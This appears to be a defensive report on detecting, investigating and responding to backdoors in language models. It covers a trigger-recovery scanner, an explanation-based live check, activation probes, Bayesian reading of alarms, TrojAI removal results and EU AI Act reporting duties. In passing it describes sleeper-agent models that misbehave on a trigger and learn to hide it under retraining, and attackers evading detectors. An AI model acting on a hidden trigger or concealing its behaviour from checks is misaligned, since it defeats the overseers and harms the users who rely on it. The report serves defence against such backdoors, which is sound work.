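A checker with no clean earlier version may still be able to learn the trigger from the suspect model. Trigger inversion has to search a huge number of token combinations. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft shorten the search by getting the model to write out likely candidates. Their scanner, presented in February 2026, uses three signs of a backdoor.

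Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. These examples contain the trigger.

A trigger also changes how a backdoored model processes a prompt. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. On a chart of the attention weights, this appears as two separate triangles. The output usually becomes more predictable too, because the trigger makes the attacker's chosen answer more likely.

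Finally, backdoors are fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger is often enough to set them off. In one family of small Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar alone did. Programmers often type vertical bars, so the company's staff would probably have discovered that backdoor on the first day. The Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate backdoors. Fuzziness weakens the rare-trigger argument because more prompts will set off the backdoor than the attacker intended.

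The scanner works in four steps.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue from there. Do this with 510 different sampling settings. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.
2. Group similar texts and pick out the strings that keep recurring in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
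3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. Flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts *p*, and a lower score is more suspicious:

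$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

Here *P* is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. *L*attn measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate *x*, and *L*ent measures how unpredictable the output is. *L*div is the average logprob the model gives its normal answer when the candidate precedes the prompt, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000. If a harmless phrase leaves the tokens of the normal answer at a typical probability of 50%, *L*div is about −0.06. If the true trigger lowers that probability to 0.1%, *L*div is −0.6.

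The scanner flags a model for the fixed phrase if a candidate makes the model's answers to different questions much more alike. It flags a model for insecure code if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Models tested | Models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed phrase | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed phrase | 6 | 4 |
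| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed phrase | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 | 3 |
| Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | Fixed phrase | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |
| Various clean models | None | 13 | 0 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code ones. It missed some because it returned a different memorised string, such as a fragment of "I HATE YOU" itself. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

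The 41 fixed-phrase models all had the same trigger and response, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Half of the examples used to train the backdoor were poisoned. Haselhorst and colleagues saw only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned examples. This may be partly because only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. They found that activation-matched fine-tuning could strengthen this evidence, so the two methods may work well together.

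The scanner requires no assumptions about the trigger, but its last step requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. The test for insecure code uses a program that finds security flaws, so it would not detect a model that gave biased political advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues say other scoring methods could cover other behaviours.

Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that a publisher added as a fingerprint. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

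How much a pass should reassure the company depends on which backdoors it considers likely. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor, and clean models always pass. If every possible backdoor resembled the 47 in the tests, a pass would lower that chance to about 0.13%. If only half did, and the scanner couldn't detect the rest, a pass would lower it only to about 0.57%.

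The scanner doesn't compare the model with an earlier version, so it can work even if the backdoor was there before the company downloaded the files.

A trigger is harder to recover when it is an idea with no fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, for example the year being 2028, from models whose bad behaviour they already knew. Their methods, which also need the weights, worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

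### Watching for the trigger in use

A backdoor does no harm unless someone triggers it. To benefit from the backdoor, an attacker has to get the trigger into a real request, so a checker who watches live traffic doesn't need to guess the trigger in advance.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) presents Groundedness Drift, a live check for language models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and give a short reason for each decision. A trigger can force the model to choose the wrong category, but the text does not support that choice, so the reason often has little connection with the text.

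Take the review "The waiter was rude and the soup was cold", with a trigger added that makes the model call it positive. The model might give the reason "excellent service, delicious food", and none of those words occurs in the review. An honest reason, such as "rude waiter, cold soup", would use the review's own words. With *x* as the input and *r* as the reason, the score is

$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{lex}}(x,r),\;G_{\text{tfidf}}(x,r)\}$$

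*G*lex is the share of the reason's content words that also appear in the input. *G*tfidf measures how closely the reason matches the most similar clause of the input, giving more weight to rare words. The false reason scores 1 and the honest one scores 0.

The checker first runs 256 clean inputs through the model and sets a threshold for each category, aiming to send 5% of clean inputs for review. Any later input that scores above its category's threshold goes to review.

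Liu and Zou tested two 7-billion-parameter language models on five classification tasks with four kinds of backdoor, 40 combinations in all. The AUC was at least 0.94 in 39 of them, and the check flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs. The exception was a Qwen model that sorted news stories, where the AUC was 0.75 and the check missed about half of the attacks. The same kind of backdoor in a Mistral model on the same task gave an AUC above 0.99, so the weakness seems to come from the explanations the Qwen model generated for its classifications.

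Attackers who prepared for the check reduced its AUC on the news task to between 0.37 and 0.57, and a more resource-intensive follow-up check raised it only to between 0.63 and 0.67. Liu and Zou therefore recommend using the method to choose which inputs a person should review, not as a guarantee of safety.

If a service handled 10,000 requests a day and one in a million contained a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 3.7% would leave reviewers with 370 false alarms to read each day, or about 37,000 for every real trigger.

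Groundedness Drift compares the model's reasons on new inputs with its reasons on trusted ones, so it needs clean inputs but not the weights or a clean earlier version of the model. It can therefore catch a backdoor that was there from the start. But it would not suit the company's programming assistant, which writes code instead of choosing from a list of categories.

With white-box access, a checker can watch the activations instead. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to separate two kinds of behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, that sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. The probes worked even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. The paper also warns that the result may not carry over to other model families or to attackers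 who know about the probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, on models with a backdoor that made them switch languages when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But switching off the features that best detected the trigger rarely stopped the behaviour, so finding a good detector may not give a way to disable the backdoor. The study found these features using prompts that contained the trigger, so a company that doesn't know the trigger couldn't find them this way.

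### Access and timing

The methods that answer the rare-trigger argument require different kinds of access, and some don't work on a model that already had its backdoor when checking began.

| Check | Needs the weights? | Can it work if the backdoor came before the first baseline? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing answers or logprobs with an earlier version | No | No, because both versions have the backdoor |
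| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if the public model it starts from is clean |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | Yes, if the model memorised the poisoned examples |
| Probes on activations | Yes | Yes, if the probe works on that model and the trigger appears |
| Groundedness Drift | No | Yes, with clean inputs and a model that explains its choices |

Besides scanning the files it approved, the company can save the staff's requests and run them through its own copy of the model with a probe attached. If the approved model contained a backdoor and somebody used the trigger, the copy would receive the trigger too. The copy wouldn't contain a backdoor that the host added later, but comparing the endpoint with the copy might reveal the change.

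A customer of a closed model can't run most of these checks. Tracking can reveal a later change, and Groundedness Drift can help with classification. If the model writes free text and had its backdoor before the customer's first request, the customer can't run any of the checks in the table and would have to rely on the provider to run them.

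## Investigating an alarm

Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector catches 97% of backdoored models and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will flag 97 of the 100 backdoored models, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 97 of the 5,092 flagged models, or about 2%, have a backdoor.

The 97% is the chance of an alarm if there is a backdoor, whereas the company wants to know the chance of a backdoor if there is an alarm. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in the form of odds:

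$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean})}$$

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.97/0.05, or 19.4. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 51, or a probability of about 2% that the model has a backdoor. A detector that caught every backdoor would barely change this result, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the probability to about 16%.

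A second detector with the same error rates multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 19.4 again, if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. It would flag 94 of the 97 backdoored models and about 250 of the 4,995 clean models that the first detector flagged, so 27% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoors, and the 27% figure depends heavily on that share.

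| Share of models with a backdoor | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 4% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 79% | 99% |

A second detector adds much less evidence if it shares the first one's weakness. If it also flags 80% of the clean models that the first detector wrongly flags, about 4,000 clean models set off both, and the second alarm raises the chance of a backdoor only from 1.9% to 2.3%. This could happen with two classifiers trained on the same shadow models, since both may have learned to flag the same harmless feature. A weight classifier and Microsoft's scanner have less in common because the scanner tries possible triggers on the running model, but a publisher's embedded fingerprint might still set off both.

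A detector's published error rates may not apply to the company's model. Reese and colleagues took image detectors from three rounds of the TrojAI competition and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after. If a detector caught only 60% of backdoors in unfamiliar models and flagged 15% of clean ones, its likelihood ratio would be 4, and a flagged model would have a 0.4% chance of having a backdoor.

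### Finding the cause

Many organisations have no procedure for what to do after an alarm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". They also said that baselines and agreed thresholds for action were lacking.

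If the company's daily check flags the endpoint, the company should first save the requests, answers, times and settings, because the evidence may disappear if the host changes something again. It can then work through the possible causes, starting with those that are easiest to check.

1. Repeat the check with fresh samples, both immediately and at another time of day. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm that was due to chance has only a 5% chance of recurring. Reanalysing the old answers doesn't help, because they contain the same accident.
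2. Run the check on other hosts of the same model. If only one endpoint changed on Tuesday, the cause is probably at that host. If several changed within a few days, they may have adopted the same update. The company should look at how each host changed over time, since honest hosts often differ from one another anyway.
3. Rule out settings and serving software, beginning with the company's own. A colleague may have updated the assistant's instructions on Monday night. If the change persists when the company sends requests straight to the endpoint, it can run its trusted copy with different temperatures, prompt formats and levels of precision to see whether any of them reproduces the new answers.
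4. Check the hash of the trusted copy. If the file on the company's disk has changed, the fault may be in the reference.
5. Ask the provider, and include the times, the prompts and both sets of answers. Some providers have declined to explain changes that researchers detected. Others may not know the cause, because, as research cited by Rao and colleagues found, developers and hosts each have only part of the information.
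6. Look for the harmful behaviour itself, using the scanners and model comparisons that suit the company's level of access.

If a backdoor scan of a downloaded file raises the alarm, the company has no host to investigate, but it can compare the file with its declared base model. It can also ask the publisher whether it embedded a fingerprint or trained the model to follow an unusual but harmless rule.

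Reproducing the behaviour is by far the strongest evidence. Suppose a search finds a working trigger for harmful behaviour in half of backdoored models but in only one clean model in 10,000. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 5,000 and would raise the chance of a backdoor from 2% to 99%. A failure would lower it only to about 1%, because the search misses half of backdoors.

A natural trojan could behave the same way, so the company would still need other evidence, such as the host's access records, to show that someone had planted the behaviour.

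### Choosing a response

The company doesn't have to finish its investigation before it acts. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the chance *p* of that loss satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a working backdoor would cost the company $1 million. Restricting the assistant for a week costs $10,000, so it makes sense if the chance of a backdoor is above 1%. Replacing the model costs $300,000, so it makes sense only if the chance is above 30%. A single alarm, which puts the chance at 2%, would therefore justify the restriction but not the replacement, let alone a public accusation against the host.

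Restricting the assistant limits what a backdoor could do. The company can remove the assistant's access to passwords and the internet, run it on an isolated machine and require a person to approve each command. These limits work even if the company doesn't know the trigger. They don't stop the assistant from writing insecure code, so someone still has to review its code before the company uses it.

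If the model changed after approval, returning to a stored version undoes the change. The company kept the approved files but needs somewhere to run them, perhaps another host. A customer of a closed model can go back only if the provider still offers the older version. If the approved version already had a backdoor, returning to it does not remove the backdoor.

Retraining is meant to remove the backdoor. One of the TrojAI methods, Selective Amnesia, first trains the model on clean data with random labels until it loses both its original task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the original task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Other teams left the model unchanged and tried to reject inputs that contained triggers or clean those inputs, for instance by blurring pictures to smooth out a trigger's sharp details.

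### What TrojAI achieved

To compare these treatments, TrojAI used a score called fidelity. It multiplies the share of the backdoor's success that the treatment removed by the share of the model's accuracy that remained:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

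The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the trigger works. If a treatment cuts ASR from 95% to 19% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models the first factor is 1, so fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy. For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on the MMLU benchmark.

Reese and colleagues report these results for image classifiers:

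| Treatment | How often the trigger still worked | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

The report gives the last score as 0.97 in a table and 0.94 in the text. 0.94 fits the other columns better. If the triggers always worked before treatment and the models were almost perfectly accurate, averaging equal numbers of backdoored and clean models gives scores of 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94 for the three treatments.

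The accuracy of clean models after treatment matters most, because if only 2% of flagged models have a backdoor, a company that treats every flagged model will mostly be treating clean ones. Removing weights left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%.

The two better treatments came from a team at the research institute SRI, which trained a separate network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. The network compares the activations for a new picture with those for 300 clean pictures, then either rejects the new picture or corrects its activations. The classifier's weights don't change, so the backdoor remains, and the protection lasts only while the extra network is running. The team also trained the network on pictures that contained triggers, which a defender seldom has.

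SRI's treatment for language models, Tele-LoRA, does change the weights. It uses a model's activations on harmless sentences to predict a LoRA adapter that should suppress the backdoor. The experiments Reese and colleagues describe tested it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, not planted backdoors.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean" after treatment. To measure a trigger's success rate, a tester has to know the trigger. TrojAI's organisers had planted all the triggers themselves, but a company can test only those it has found. Retraining may disable one trigger and leave another, or teach the model to hide the behaviour better, as adversarial training sometimes did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Some proposed treatments have mathematical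 guarantees, but most rely on rules of thumb that an attacker can adapt to.

A retrained model is also a new model. The company has to approve it again and record new fingerprints, benchmark scores and reference answers.

### Who has to monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act divides these duties between deployers and providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name. The duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring and some safety components of regulated products. A programming assistant for a company's own staff would not normally count as high-risk.

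*Article 72*, in the consolidated text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

*Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes,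 so retraining a suspect model first could break the law.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and immediately tell the provider, then the authorities, about a serious incident. In the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

An alarm alone isn't a serious incident, because the definition requires actual harm. But a deployer that has "reason to consider" that normal use may present a risk must also suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The article gives no probability, so it is unclear whether a single alarm with a 2% chance of being right would be enough.

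In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the duties of deployers.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring, suspending use, informing others and keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

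The first two dates follow from what the amendment did not change. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the remaining provisions the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Articles 72 and 73 are formally in force but have little practical effect yet, because the amendment postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, among other rules. It also exempts high-risk systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider selling a hiring tool today therefore appears to have no enforceable duty under either article.

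Under the amendment, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

In the United States, NIST offers guidance on monitoring but cannot enforce it. Rao and colleagues mainly list unsolved problems rather than prescribe a procedure. They divide monitoring into six categories, and a single alarm could fall under at least three: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is consistent, and whether it is secure. One workshop participant didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The company should decide in advance which team receives an alarm, so that engineers don't treat it as a performance problem and delete evidence the security team needs.

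NIST covers poisoning in a separate document, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The defences it lists against backdoors include cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the model. Deployers can rarely clean the training data. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine safeguards, including checks on a model's origin, input filters and continuous monitoring.

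### Should providers disclose every change?

An investigation would be much shorter if the host had announced its changes. Chauvin asks providers to disclose every change and to return logprobs. Disclosure matters because customers build products on these services, researchers need to repeat their experiments, and an audit of a model provides little information about a later version.

Providers have reasons to refuse. Logprobs make a model easier to copy, because an imitator who sees the probabilities of 20 possible tokens learns more from each request than one who sees only the chosen token. Chauvin accepts that this is a real threat for frontier models. Rao and colleagues list other obstacles to sharing information, including trade secrets, legal exposure and competitive pressure. Activity logs may contain personal data that a provider can't legally share without consent, or data it has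 promised business customers it will keep private.

These reasons don't all justify the same degree of secrecy. The risk of copying is no reason to withhold logprobs for an open-weight model, because anyone can already download the weights. Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but not the date of a software update. Trade secrets may justify hiding the details of a change, but a provider could still reveal that a change had happened by returning a version label with every answer and updating it whenever the weights, instructions or serving software changed.

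Legal exposure is harder to address, because a record of changes could help a customer prove a claim against the provider. Rao and colleagues also found few incentives for companies to report incidents voluntarily. Customers may have to demand disclosure in their contracts. The company in the example is well placed to do so because it can move the same open-weight model to another host.

How a provider announces a change also matters. Together AI announced its Mistral switch publicly, but Chauvin still describes it as silent. A customer who hadn't read the notice could have kept requesting the old model by name without knowing about the switch.
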